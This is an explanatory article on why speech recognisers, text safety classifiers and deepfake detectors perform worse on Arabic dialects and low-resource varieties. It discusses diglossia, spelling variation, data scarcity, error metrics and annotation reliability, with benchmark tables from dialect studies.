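# Why safety classifiers and deepfake detectors do worse on dialects and low-resource languages

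## Dialects, standard languages and the systems that screen speech

Online platforms and chatbot companies handle far more text and speech than their staff could review, so they use models to screen it first. Safety classifiers label a text, prompt or transcript as safe or harmful, and deepfake detectors score a recording or video as genuine or synthetic. Developers have built both mostly on English and standard written languages, and both often do worse on the varieties people speak at home. More than 400 million people speak some variety of Arabic, for example, but none of them grew up speaking the one taught in schools and printed in newspapers.

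### Diglossia

Linguists use the term diglossia for a community's use of two varieties of a language, a formal one for writing and official speech and another for daily talk. Ferguson (1959), in *Diglossia*, brought the term into English from French and based the definition on Arabic, Modern Greek, Swiss German and Haitian Creole. In each case, a "high" variety exists in addition to the ordinary regional dialects, which Ferguson called "low" without meaning it as an insult. The high variety differs sharply from the dialects, has a heavily codified and often more complex grammar, and has a large and respected literature. People learn it mainly at school and use it for most writing and formal speech. The most important part of the definition is its last clause, that the high variety "is not used by any sector of the community for ordinary conversation".

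Diglossia differs from the more familiar case of a standard language with regional dialects. Ferguson's example of the latter was Persian, whose standard resembles the everyday speech of Tehran. A program that learns from standard Persian therefore learns something close to how one large group of people talks, but learning from formal Arabic doesn't teach a program any large group's everyday speech.

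Diglossic communities use a high variety of their language for sermons, university lectures, news broadcasts and editorials, and a low variety for family conversation, radio soap operas and captions on political cartoons. People will read a newspaper aloud in the high variety and then argue about the story in the low one. Ferguson's 1959 list of these uses also put personal letters under the high variety, but that part is now dated. *A Survey of Code-switched Arabic NLP* (Hamed, Sabty and colleagues, 2025) places informal writing with the dialects. Much of what screening systems have to judge today, such as comment threads and private messages, is written dialect, which had little place in Ferguson's list.

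The two varieties share most of their vocabulary but differ in some of the most common words. "He saw" is *ra'a* in formal Arabic and *shaf* in Cairo, and "now" is *al-'ana* in formal Arabic and *dilwa'ti* in Cairo. Formal Arabic nouns also have endings that mark three cases, which dialect nouns lack. Ferguson noted that when a newspaper quoted someone who had said *shaf*, it printed *ra'a*. News text can therefore leave out the dialect even when it quotes dialect speakers, which matters to anyone who collects it to train a model.

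Schiffman (1999), in *Ferguson's original formulation*, credits Fishman with extending the term "diglossia" in 1967 to unrelated languages, such as Sanskrit as the high variety and Kannada as the low one in India. Ferguson's narrower sense, which covers only varieties of the same language, is the useful one for screening systems. A single label like "Arabic" or "Tamil" (another language that Ferguson thought fitted his definition exactly) covers both varieties, so it can hide which one a system handles well.

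### The varieties of Arabic

Modern Standard Arabic, or MSA, is the formal Arabic of news, schooling and official writing, and nobody's first spoken variety. Beneath it the dialects run from Morocco to Oman. Habash, Eryani and colleagues, in *Unified Guidelines and Resources for Arabic Dialect Orthography*, sort 28 city dialects into four regions:

| Region | Sub-regions | Some of the cities |
|---|---|---|
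| Maghreb | Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia, Libya | Rabat, Algiers, Tunis, Tripoli |
| Nile Basin | Egypt, Sudan | Cairo, Aswan, Khartoum |
| Fertile Crescent | South Levant, North Levant, Iraq | Jerusalem, Beirut, Baghdad |
| Arabian Peninsula | Hijaz, Najd, Gulf, Oman, Yemen | Jeddah, Riyadh, Doha, Muscat, Sana'a |

The borders between dialects are approximate because speech changes gradually from one town to the next. The international standard for language codes lists 28 active varieties of Arabic. In *NADI 2026*, the report of a shared competition in Arabic dialect processing, Sullivan, Talafha and colleagues (2026) consider even this list too coarse because it misses differences between cities and between urban and rural speech.

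No Arabic dialect has an official spelling. According to CAMeL Guidelines' *CODA*, the manual for a spelling convention that researchers designed for computer models, this is because no dialect has a language academy or a large edited literature that follows one standard. Writers improvise, either spelling a word as it sounds or keeping its formal spelling. *The Arabic Generality Score* (2025) gives the example of "heart", which is *qalb* in MSA. Speakers in Beirut replace the *q* with a catch in the throat and say something like *'alb*, but it is normal to write the word with or without the *q*.

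When a word involves several such choices, its possible spellings multiply. Habash and colleagues found 27 spellings online of one Egyptian Arabic word meaning "he does not say it". The most common, with about 26,000 search hits, is a single written word. The next, with about 13,000, writes the negative *ma* as a separate word. Variants can be converted to one form before a model processes them, but a crude conversion can erase differences in meaning. *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (2026) gives the example of a word that means "asked" with a hamza, the sign for a glottal stop, and "leaked" without it.

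Many people also write Arabic in Latin letters, which is known as Arabizi. The practice began when early phones handled Arabic script badly. Numerals stand for sounds that English and French lack, often because they look like the Arabic letter, such as 3 for *ayn* and 7 for a breathy *h*. *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* (Keleg, Ben Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) lists four spellings of "my love" (7abibi, 7bbi, 7abebe and 7bibi) and notes that *matar* can mean either "airport" or "rain". Arabizi survives even though Arabic keyboards are now widely available. In the paper's survey, several Egyptians had given it up, while some Lebanese, Moroccans and Tunisians preferred it to Arabic script. The volunteers came largely through research networks and personal contacts, so they may not be typical. A filter that works only on Arabic script will miss Arabizi, and one that treats all text in Latin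 letters as English or French will misread it.

Speakers also code-switch, which means they mix two languages, or a dialect and its standard form, within a conversation or a sentence. Hamed and colleagues report Arabic mixed with English in Egypt, Jordan and the Gulf, and Arabic mixed with both French and English in Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia and Lebanon. Speakers can switch between sentences, within a sentence or within a single word. One of the paper's examples, meaning "we have to evaluate the models today before the deadline", puts an Arabic prefix on the English verb "evaluate" and an Arabic article on "models", then ends in English. Switches between MSA and a dialect are harder to mark, because the two share so many written words that a reader often cannot tell which variety a word belongs to.

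### Dialectal and low-resource

A language or dialect is low-resource when it has little recorded, written or labelled material from which to train a system. It can still have many speakers. About 27 million people speak Saidi Arabic, the variety of Upper Egypt, but *Arab Voices* (Sullivan, Elmadany and colleagues, 2026) lists 31 datasets of transcribed Arabic speech, and none has a Saidi label.

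Some researchers object to the term "low-resource". *High-Resource Methodological Bias in Low-Resource Investigations* (2022) calls it questionable to apply "low-resourced" to a language in which millions of people communicate. Those people do produce plenty of speech and text, but engineers need data that someone has recorded, transcribed, labelled and made available. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of 150 papers, finds that researchers use the label for different reasons: too little data, too few trained specialists, missing software tools, or poverty and political neglect. Quechua, which has millions of speakers in South America, appears in the review as low-resource.

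Being a dialect and being low-resource are separate properties. Amharic has a standard written form, but researchers still class it as low-resource. Egyptian Arabic is a dialect and has more transcribed speech than many national languages. The two properties often coincide in Arabic. *Building Better* (2024) lists Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) as high-resource and Moroccan and Tunisian Arabic as mid- to low-resource. But they would call for different remedies. A shortage calls for more data, whereas a system may have plenty of "Arabic" data and still fail on dialect because nearly all of that data is MSA.

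### Three screening systems

A text safety classifier first cuts a message into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list that its developers compiled from training text. A common MSA word may be one token, while an unusual dialect spelling may break into several fragments that carry little meaning alone. A language model, pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled text, converts the tokens into a row of numbers, *h*, that represents the message. A classification layer then computes a score:

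p = σ(w · h + b)

Here *w* and *b* are numbers that the layer learns from labelled examples, and σ is a function that converts any result to a number between 0 and 1. During training, an algorithm adjusts *w* and *b* until messages that people have marked harmful score near 1 and those marked harmless score near 0. In use, the platform flags a message if its score is above a set threshold. It may then remove a post, send it to a human moderator or stop a prompt before it reaches a chatbot. Some companies instead give a large language model the message and a written policy, and use it to classify the message. This method produces the label differently, but the kinds of error are the same.

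Dialect can cause problems at each stage. The token list may fit its spellings badly, the pretraining text may contain little of it, and the people who labeled the data may have misunderstood it.

Systems that screen speech usually put a speech recogniser in front of a text classifier. The recogniser converts a digital recording, typically 16,000 measurements of the sound wave per second, into a transcript, which the classifier scores like any other text. The classifier can't recover anything the recogniser loses. If the recogniser replaces a threatening dialect word with a harmless Modern Standard Arabic word that sounds similar, even a perfect text classifier will pass the clip. Suppose the recogniser preserves the decisive words in 80% of harmful clips and the classifier catches 90% of those. The pipeline then catches 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of harmful clips, assuming it misses every clip whose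 decisive words the recogniser got wrong. The transcript also omits tone of voice, so a joke and a threat can produce the same text.

Developers can avoid the transcript by running a classifier directly on the output of a speech encoder, a network pretrained on large amounts of audio. Most encoders learn from unlabelled audio, but some are taken from speech recognisers trained on transcripts. Sullivan and colleagues used the encoder from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, in a baseline system for NADI 2026 that recognises what a Tunisian speaker wants. The system averages the encoder's output over the length of the clip and passes the average to classification layers. This method avoids the problem of spelling, but it still depends on how well the encoder handles the dialect.

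Deepfake detectors commonly have this second design. *ArFake* (Elsetohy, Ehab and colleagues, 2025) passes each clip through a pretrained encoder such as Whisper or HuBERT, which turns the sound into a compact numerical description. Two small layers and a final classification layer then label the clip genuine or synthetic. The training data combines real recordings in eight Arabic dialects with the same sentences spoken by voice generators, so that each class contains every dialect. A detector of this kind looks for traces of synthesis, perhaps an oddly smooth pitch or a missing breath, without needing to identify the words. Such traces might be the same in any language, but this is an open question, because an encoder that has processed little Moroccan or Yemeni speech may describe it poorly, and the detector has only that description to use.

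### Error rates, base rates and what a flag is worth

A screening system's false positive rate is the share of harmless or genuine items it wrongly flags, and its miss rate is the share of harmful or fake items it lets through. Raising the threshold for flagging an item lowers the false positive rate but raises the miss rate. The equal error rate (EER) is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal, and lower is better. It lets researchers compare detectors with one number, without first agreeing on a threshold.

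That convenience is a drawback when comparing dialects, because groups with equal EERs can still be treated quite unequally. Suppose every dialect clip, genuine or fake, scores 0.1 higher than an equivalent clip in MSA. The EER on dialect stays the same, because the ranking of the dialect clips has not changed. But a platform that sets one threshold on MSA and applies it to everyone will now flag more genuine dialect speakers.

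The base rate, the share of items in a collection that really are harmful or fake, matters just as much. Take 10,000 clips of which 1% are fake, and a detector whose false positive rate and miss rate are both 5%:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Genuine | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The detector catches 95 of the 100 fakes, and it also flags 495 genuine clips. Only 95 of its 590 flags are right, about 16%. That share is the precision. Recall is the share of fakes caught, here 95%. Writing *r* for the base rate, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false positive rate, the general formula is:

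precision = r(1 − m) / [r(1 − m) + (1 − r)f]

With half the clips fake, the same detector would have a precision of 95%. With one clip in a thousand fake, its precision would be about 2%. Test collections tend to contain a high share of fakes, which raises precision. Synthetic clips made up almost 70% of the ArFake training set, and in a collection with that mix about 98% of this hypothetical detector's flags would be correct. If both error rates rose from 5% to 10% for speakers of some dialect, with 1% of clips fake again, that difference of five percentage points would double the number of genuine clips wrongly flagged, from 495 to 990, and precision would fall to about 8%.

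Accuracy, the share of all items that a system labels correctly, conceals most of this. The detector in the table is 95% accurate, and one that flagged nothing at all would be 99% accurate. Researchers on text classifiers therefore often report macro-F1. For each class, F1 combines precision and recall in a score from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes, weighting rare and common classes equally. In the example, F1 is about 0.28 for fakes and 0.97 for genuine clips, so macro-F1 is about 0.62. The detector that flags nothing gets about 0.50.

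Speech recognisers are scored by word error rate (WER), which is the number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. WER can exceed 100% because of spelling differences alone. For example, the reference transcript might write the Egyptian for "he does not say it" as one word, while the recogniser writes it as two, with the *ma* separate. Under strict scoring, that is one substitution and one insertion for a single spoken word, a WER of 200%, although any Egyptian reader would accept the transcript. Part of a high WER on dialect can therefore come from the scoring, and how much depends on how thoroughly the researchers reconciled spellings before they counted.

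All these figures depend on labels that people supplied. The usual check on those labels is kappa, which measures how much annotators agree beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If two annotators agree on 90% of comments, and each marks one comment in ten as harmful, chance alone would produce agreement on 82%. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, so the 90% makes the labels look more reliable than they are. The figures also hold only for material like the test material. A domain shift is a difference between training and use, such as a new microphone, voice generator, topic or dialect. Several of these often change together, so a poor score on dialect recordings does not by itself show that the dialect caused it.

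Researchers and critics of the industry have offered four main accounts of why these systems do worse on dialects. Three attribute the problem to a shortage of training data, to faulty labels, or to too little spending on staff and tools. The fourth is that dialect matters less than it seems, because capable multilingual models apply what they learn from one variety to others.

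## The view that dialects lack training data

Researchers who build dialect datasets mostly blame scarcity. In *Casablanca*, Talafha, Kadaoui and colleagues (2024) attribute the gap in speech technology largely to missing datasets, and they built a corpus of eight Arabic dialects to fill part of it. By the same reasoning, a screening model trained mostly on Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) will treat dialect as unusual MSA. Speech recognition is a good test of this explanation because researchers have measured its performance dialect by dialect. It also affects safety directly, since a harmful word that the recogniser misses never reaches the text classifier.

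### The dialect share of Arabic data

The 31 public datasets of transcribed speech in *Arab Voices* hold about 6,270 hours. Going by Sullivan and colleagues' labels, datasets mainly in dialect make up roughly 700 of those hours, or 11%, while Quran recitation makes up almost 800. One corpus of Saudi broadcasts supplies 438 of the dialect hours, and the other dialect datasets together make up about 4% of all 6,270 hours.

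News corpora also contain some dialect, but not much. Sullivan and colleagues used a program to score how dialectal the wording was in MGB-2, a corpus of about 1,150 hours of Al Jazeera broadcasts. Only 1% of the utterances, about 11 hours of speech, scored as mostly dialect.

Private collections can be less lopsided. In *Sada-ASR*, Khaled, Abd-Elnaser and colleagues (2026) describe the recogniser that their company, EchoNova of Dubai, uses for customer-service calls. Nearly half of its training audio in the nine varieties they tested is MSA. Roughly 20% is Egyptian and 17% Saudi, while Lebanese, Omani and Qatari each make up less than 2%.

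Text is harder to count because its dialect labels are unreliable. While collecting dialect prompts to test language models, Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues (2026), in *AMIYA Shared Task*, found that many sentences labeled as dialect were in Modern Standard Arabic, so they had to filter the sentences by how dialectal the wording was. The collections they gathered for training also vary widely in size. One Moroccan collection has 155 million tokens, some from formal writing, while a collection of Egyptian Facebook posts has 200,000 words.

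New speech data is slow to make. For the Casablanca corpus, 15 native speakers picked episodes of television series on YouTube, and 27 annotators spent six months transcribing 48 hours of them, less than two hours each. All the annotators had or were studying for graduate degrees in language processing. Copyright prevents the team from distributing the videos, so it publishes links and timestamps. Part of the corpus is lost whenever somebody takes an episode down. EchoNova employs more than 100 annotators, along with reviewers who audit their work and professional writers for the hardest clips.

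### How scarcity becomes error

A recogniser like Whisper writes its transcript one token at a time, and each token depends partly on the sound and partly on what usually comes next in its training transcripts. When the sound is unclear or unfamiliar, the recogniser tends to write the more common word, which in most Arabic training data is the MSA word. Khaled and colleagues found that their own system, when transcribing Lebanese, wrote the MSA *kathir* for the Lebanese *ktir* ("a lot") 265 times and often replaced the Lebanese words for "this" and "we" with their MSA equivalents. In the same test, Microsoft's recogniser never replaced *ktir* with *kathir* and made the other substitutions far less often, so the errors come from the training and not from the sound of Lebanese.

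Unlike those substitutions, other errors in the same transcripts changed the meaning. The system sometimes dropped a letter from a verb prefix, which turned "he becomes" into "I become", and it left out short words such as "no". Either kind of error could make a classifier confuse a threat with a report of a threat, or consent with refusal.

The lack of a standard spelling makes the data shortage worse, because a word's examples are split among its spellings. Casablanca's Jordanian annotators wrote "I sent it to her" as one word, two words and three. Almajai (2026), in *Itgan at NADI 2026 shared task*, examined 3,152 transcribed clips from more than fifteen local varieties. Even after merging the most common letter variants, Almajai found 844 words with more than one spelling, which made up 21.9% of all the words in the transcripts. No recogniser could match both spellings of such a word.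 Merging the variants before scoring lowered an untuned Whisper model's WER from 62.2% to 57.2%, so about five points of the apparent error came only from spelling differences.

Tokenisation is the weakest part of the scarcity argument. An English-trained tokeniser does badly on Arabic. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) gives the example of a single Arabic word, meaning "and they will recognize it", that GPT-2's tokeniser splits into eleven pieces. Newer multilingual tokenisers split it into fewer, larger ones. But there is little sign that dialect needs more tokens per word than MSA, as the argument would predict. In *Morphemes Without Borders*, Alakeel, Qwaider and colleagues (2026) ran seven tokenisers on MSA news and Egyptian text, and all seven used slightly fewer tokens per word on the Egyptian. GPT-4o's averaged 1.76 on MSA and 1.69 on Egyptian, and Llama 3's averaged 2.15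 and 1.94.

The count partly reflects the simpler structure of Egyptian words. The corpora's own segmentation divides MSA words into 1.80 parts on average, such as a stem and an attached pronoun, and Egyptian words into 1.57. Six of the seven tokenisers produce between 3% and 14% more tokens per part for Egyptian than for MSA. Egyptian is also the dialect developers are most likely to have collected, and the count might look worse for Moroccan or Arabizi.

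Splitting words into more tokens didn't predict poor performance either. Alakeel and colleagues asked each tokeniser's language model to build Arabic words from invented roots. GPT-4, which split words most, got 92% right, while ALLaM, a Saudi model that split them least, got 20%. The task tested grammar rather than harm detection, but the result makes splitting a doubtful explanation on its own. More data might not fix the splitting anyway. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that a tokeniser trained on equal amounts of each language still used 1.97 tokens per Arabic word and 1.53 per English word, and attributes the difference to how Arabic words are formed.

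### Recognition errors by dialect

Talafha and colleagues ran Whisper on Casablanca without further training. Two years later, the organisers of NADI 2026 degraded unreleased Casablanca recordings to imitate a very poor connection, which removed nearly everything above 2 kHz. Almajai tuned Whisper models on 1,600 of these clips from each country. The two columns below come from different clips with different sound quality, so the figures are best compared within each column.

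| Country | Whisper large-v3, original audio, WER | Almajai's tuned models, low-bandwidth audio, WER |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 40% | 44% |
| Egypt | 49% | 58% |
| Palestine | 50% | 39% |
| UAE | 53% | 44% |
| Yemen | 59% | 63% |
| Morocco | 83% | 60% |
| Algeria | 84% | 72% |
| Mauritania | 86% | 77% |

Almajai's entry was tuned only on the competition's data, which was the same amount for every country, but its error rate was still about twice as high for Mauritanian speakers as for Palestinians. The entry came seventh of nine, so lower error rates are possible. Whisper's earlier training may explain part of the gap, since it probably included far more Levantine speech than Mauritanian. Noise explains less of it. Within each country, the noisier half of the clips had a WER 8.6 points higher, but average noise differed little between countries.

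NADI 2026 had two other recognition tests, one on mixed dialects with no labels and one on Tunisians switching into French and English. NADI's *Call For Participation* (2026) and the results that Sullivan and colleagues published give this picture:

| Test | Training data supplied | Untuned Whisper, WER | Best entry, WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low bandwidth, eight countries | 1,600 clips per country | 81.4% | 43.2% |
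| Mixed dialects | None, only about 3,000 development clips | 57.9% | 44.2% |
| Tunisian with French and English | 38 hours | 88.6% | 14.4% |

The fall was 74 points in the test with 38 hours of matching speech and 14 points in the test with no training set. This appears to be the scarcity view's best evidence, but some of the Tunisian gain came from learning how the organisers wrote things down. About a third of the words in the practice set were French or English in Latin letters, and in the Casablanca experiments Whisper had failed to write any such words in Latin script. Almajai's Tunisian system had also learned the organisers' use of the hamza so well that removing it from the output raised WER from 17% to 27%. Even so, getting six words in seven right on spontaneous Tunisian is a large improvement. Almajai's best single model still had a higher error rate on the dialect than on the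 foreign words, getting 20.2% of words in Arabic script wrong and 12.5% of those in Latin script.

The strongest commercial systems now do much better than Whisper. Khaled and colleagues tested twelve recognisers in October 2026 on 120 hours of speech that they had not released. Six of the twelve appear below, the last two of which anyone can download:

| Variety | Sada-ASR | Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-2 | Google Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | OpenAI gpt-transcribe | Jais-ASR | Whisper large-v3 |
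|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | 5.6% | 7.0% | 8.0% | 7.6% | 7.8% | 14.7% |
| Egyptian | 9.5% | 13.3% | 14.3% | 17.8% | 16.6% | 28.1% |
| Kuwaiti | 14.3% | 14.8% | 19.2% | 19.6% | 19.8% | 31.0% |
| Saudi | 14.7% | 16.9% | 20.7% | 21.2% | 21.1% | 31.1% |
| Qatari | 15.8% | 17.0% | 20.7% | 22.2% | 20.3% | 32.0% |
| Omani | 16.1% | 20.4% | 22.4% | 23.2% | 22.7% | 33.9% |
| Emirati | 18.6% | 20.2% | 24.9% | 26.3% | 23.9% | 37.2% |
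| Syrian | 20.2% | 20.0% | 25.7% | 26.9% | 26.5% | 39.6% |
| Lebanese | 25.0% | 23.1% | 31.7% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 45.4% |

EchoNova was evaluating its own product here, though it reported losing on Lebanese and has released a sixth of the test set. All twelve systems did worse on every dialect than on MSA. The gap between MSA and the dialect average has shrunk from about 20 points for Whisper to 11 for Sada-ASR, but the MSA error rate has fallen proportionally more. The average dialect WER is 2.4 times the MSA rate for Whisper and 3.0 times for Sada-ASR.

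The test also leaves out North Africa, Iraq, Sudan and Yemen. On the public Casablanca test, which includes Algeria, Morocco, Mauritania and Yemen, Sada-ASR had a word error rate (WER) of 41.7%, lower than any published figure Khaled and colleagues found.

### What a lost word does to the classifier

Suppose a classifier can detect a spoken threat only if three particular words are transcribed correctly. If the speech recogniser gets each word right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets all three right with probability *p*³. That is 22% at 60% accuracy per word and 86% at 95%. If the classifier catches 90% of threats in perfect transcripts, the same classifier would catch about 19% of spoken threats at 60% word accuracy and 77% at 95%.

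If WER is treated as the chance of losing any given word, Microsoft's 7% on MSA means that all three words are transcribed correctly about 80% of the time, and its 23% on Lebanese means about 46%. For untuned Whisper on Moroccan speech, the chance is below 1%. These estimates are crude because WER also counts insertions and harmless spelling differences.

Errors are also probably not independent, because a noisy clip or a fast speaker spoils several words at once. In the extreme case, a recogniser with 60% accuracy transcribes 60% of clips perfectly and gets every word wrong in the rest, so all three words survive 60% of the time, rather than the 22% expected if errors were independent. Insults and slang could survive less often if they are rarer in the training data than ordinary words. None of these recognition studies ran a safety classifier on its transcripts, so they don't show how often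 all three words survive in real systems.

### Where more data has brought little

The amount of data often matters less than its kind. Talafha and colleagues tested several versions of Whisper given extra training on different Arabic corpora. The version tuned on MGB-2, whose 1,200 hours are mostly formal broadcasts, did worst, with an average word error rate of 98% across the eight dialects. The same model averaged 63% without tuning. A version tuned on only 16 hours of Egyptian YouTube videos averaged 66%, and one tuned on 14 hours of Moroccan videos cut the Moroccan error rate from 85% to 62%.

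Small amounts of speech in the right dialects can therefore reduce errors substantially. When Talafha and colleagues tuned a newer version of Whisper on Casablanca's training portion, its WER on Algerian fell from 84% to 58%. That portion has about 32 hours of speech in eight dialects, including less than three hours of Algerian. Almajai's results also suggest that training on other dialects helps up to a point. Tuning on clips from all eight countries and then on Algerian gave a WER of 66.6%, compared with 74.0% for tuning on Algerian alone.

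The hours of training data in a dialect are a poor predictor of its error rate. None of the datasets in *Arab Voices* has Sudanese as a main variety, yet the best of 14 downloadable models had a word error rate of 36% on it. Moroccan has its own 54-hour corpus, but the best model's word error rate on Moroccan was 80%. Omani and Qatari are as scarce as Lebanese in EchoNova's training data, but their error rates are close to that of Saudi, probably because the data includes a large amount of Saudi speech, which resembles them.

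The result that fits the scarcity view least well comes from *Almieyar* (Ghahroodi, Madkoor and colleagues, 2026). *Almieyar* tested 12 speech recognisers on newly recorded speech in 17 dialects, which no model could have trained on. The best recogniser overall, OpenAI's GPT-4o-transcribe, had a word error rate of 31% on Sudanese and 28% on a group combining Iraqi with Ahwazi, an Iranian variety that had almost no earlier speech recognition research. Its worst result was 50%, on Egyptian, one of the best-resourced dialects. This is weak evidence, however, because each dialect has only about 50 minutes of speech. The paper says each speaker contributed roughly that much, so the Egyptian score may reflect very few voices or a poor recording.

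A model's accuracy can drop sharply under new recording conditions even when it has training data for every dialect. In NADI 2026's dialect identification test, the baseline model had trained on ten hours per dialect. It was 81% accurate on recordings like its training data and 29% accurate on new recordings from six countries. The best entry reached 56%. A platform with a separate recogniser for each dialect would have to identify the speaker's dialect to choose the right one. In Almajai's low-bandwidth test, a recogniser specialised for one country lowered WER by an average of 1.9 points for that country and raised it by 1.4 points for the others. Choosing the recogniser with an automatic dialect label that was right 65% of the time achieved less than half of the possible gain.

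People who build dialect datasets are therefore right that missing data causes errors. The missing data is everyday speech from the particular region, recorded in varied conditions and transcribed with consistent spelling, which another thousand hours of news would not supply.

### Skipping the transcript

NADI 2026 offers some evidence that transcribing speech before classifying it can still work better than classifying the audio directly, though it tested voice commands and not harmful speech. Defenders of newer systems consider this cascade out of date, because a model that processes audio directly can't lose words in transcription. Teams had to identify what Tunisian speakers wanted in 989 recordings about matters such as email, weather, music and cooking. The two best entries transcribed the speech and then classified the text by its distinctive words, a decades-old method. They scored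 76.9 and 71.5 out of 100 on weighted F1. A large audio model that its team had tuned for the task scored 66.9, and the organisers' baseline, which also skipped the transcript, scored 11.1.

The teams also differed in many other ways, so the ranking doesn't prove that transcribing first is better. The winner used a recent recogniser that the AI company Cohere had specialised for Arabic, and a good transcript may have mattered more than the rest of the system's design. That recogniser produced the second-best result on NADI's mixed dialects without any tuning, but came last of the twelve systems in EchoNova's comparison. A direct model also has little chance to use its main advantage, access to tone of voice, on requests for the weather.

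## The view that the labels are at fault

Collecting more dialect data helps little if the wrong people label it or use the wrong definitions. A lot of labelled Arabic text already exists, including about 32,000 comments that Al Jazeera deleted from its website and 15,050 YouTube comments that annotators checked for hate speech. Critics of the labels object that annotators judge dialects they don't speak, that companies apply harm categories they worked out in English, and that developers let language models do the labelling.

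Even a low rate of labelling errors matters because harmful items are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 dialect comments are hateful, and annotators recognise all of them but also misread 5% of the harmless ones as hateful. That adds 45 wrong labels to 100 right ones, so 31% of the "hateful" training examples are harmless. If the test set contains the same errors, a perfect classifier will appear to miss 31% of the hate speech, and one that copies the annotators' mistakes will get a perfect score. Collecting more data partly averages out random mistakes, but not a misunderstanding that annotators share, because they repeat it in each new batch.

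### Annotators who don't speak the dialect

Some Arabic words and phrases change meaning completely from one country to another. *Towards Responsible Natural Language Annotation for the Varieties of Arabic* (Bergman and Diab, 2022) gives the example of *zamel*, a slur in Morocco and a style of singing in Yemen. A Levantine phrase that wishes someone good health means "go to hell" in Moroccan Arabic. An annotator who knows only one meaning has no reason to suspect a mistake, so they won't skip the item or ask for help.

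Bergman and Diab, who worked at Meta, studied Facebook posts from ten Arab countries, about 3,000 per country. They compared labels from annotators living in Morocco with labels from experts on each country. Both groups marked posts "delete" or "ignore" under the same hate speech guidelines. If the experts' labels are taken as correct, the Morocco-based annotators were most accurate on Moroccan posts, at 87%. They were also more lenient towards Moroccan posts than towards those from any other country except Saudi Arabia, which had by far the fewest posts.

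Bergman and Diab offer two explanations for the leniency. Annotators may recognise sarcasm and idiom in a dialect they know, or they may just give their own group the benefit of the doubt. The accuracy figure is also hard to interpret, because the Moroccan experts agreed with each other on 92% of posts and the Egyptian experts on only 64%. An outsider could hardly match the Egyptian experts closely when those experts often disagreed with each other, so part of the Moroccan advantage may come from more consistent reference labels.

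A writer's own account of what a sentence meant is a better reference. Abu Farha and Magdy (2022), in *The Effect of Arabic Dialect Familiarity on Data Annotation*, asked 22 native Arabic speakers, only one of them a Gulf speaker, to find the sarcasm in 1,400 sentences, 200 of which the writers had intended as sarcastic. Annotators generally did best on their own dialect or on Egyptian, which nearly all of them said they knew. But Maghrebi speakers who said they didn't know Levantine did better on Levantine sentences than those who said they did. Overall F1 on the sarcastic sentences ranged from 0.48 for Maghrebi speakers to 0.58 for Levantine speakers. Written sarcasm is evidently hard for everyone, and unfamiliar dialect explains only part of the difficulty.

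The annotators also had trouble telling which variety they were reading. Egyptians labelled 54% of the MSA sentences as Egyptian. The first annotator's judgment of a text's variety is therefore too unreliable to use for matching texts with native speakers.

Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater (2024), in *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets*, tested the mismatch theory on far more data. They gathered 15 sets of labels, covering nine collections of Arabic text, in which sentences were randomly assigned to annotators who spoke various dialects. A model scored each sentence from 0 for MSA to 1 for strongly dialectal. They then sorted the sentences into ten bands by score and calculated the share of sentences in each band that all annotators had labelled the same way. If annotators struggle with unfamiliar dialects, that share should fall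 as the score rises.

Twelve of the label sets covered things such as sentiment, sarcasm, stance and offensive language, and agreement fell clearly in eight of them, often by a large margin. In the other three label sets, annotators had to name the dialect itself, and they agreed more on strongly dialectal sentences than on mildly dialectal ones, presumably because the strong ones contain more clues to where the writer comes from. This makes it less likely that annotators were simply careless with dialect.

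The result is weaker for safety than for sentiment or sarcasm. Three of the twelve sets covered offensive language or hate speech, and only one of them, a set of YouTube comments, showed the clear decline. An Iraqi, an Egyptian and a Libyan had labelled it. Across tasks, the decline was most consistent among sentences that the majority considered harmless or neutral. Keleg and colleagues suggest that annotators can recognise a comment as offensive from a single familiar insult, but have to understand the whole comment to be sure it is harmless. One strongly dialectal comment contained the MSA for "you insect", and all three annotators called it hate speech. If this explanation is right, mismatched annotators will tend to produce false alarms, although they would also miss a threat made in slang they didn't know.

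Keleg and colleagues did not know which dialects most of the annotators spoke, so they could not test mismatch directly. People also use dialect for jokes and personal remarks, which may be harder to label even for native speakers. Neither Keleg and colleagues nor the two earlier teams trained one classifier on native speakers' labels and another on outsiders' labels, which would show how much these labeling errors harm a classifier's performance in use.

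### What high agreement shows

One objection to this view is that native speakers with clear guidelines agree very well. The best evidence for this is *AraSafe* (Mubarak, Mohamed and Hawasly, 2025). Over three months, 110 people wrote more than 120,000 prompts for Arabic chatbots, and the team drew a random sample of 12,141. Two specialists in Arabic computational linguistics independently marked each prompt as safe or as one of eight kinds of harm, and the team settled their disagreements. The specialists agreed on whether a prompt was safe or harmful 97% of the time, which puts kappa at roughly 0.84, also a high figure. They agreed less often, 82% of the time, on the kind of harm. For example, one marked "How to treat a bone fracture?" as safe, while the other marked it as non-expert medical advice.

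But an automatic classifier identified 84% of the prompts as MSA, so overall agreement would still be 97% if the two specialists had agreed on 99.3% of the MSA prompts and only 85% of the dialect ones. Both specialists were also Egyptian, so they would probably misread a Tunisian prompt in the same way, and their agreement on it wouldn't prove that either had understood it.

Mubarak and colleagues also found errors in the final labels. They examined 200 of the 1,267 prompts where a language model disagreed with the annotators, and concluded that the human label was wrong in about 10% of them. One mislabeled prompt, marked safe, asked whether it was permissible to sell an organ for money. If the 200 are typical, about 127 of the 1,267 labels are wrong, which is 1% of the whole set but large relative to its 1,258 harmful prompts. The check misses errors that the model and the annotators both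 made.

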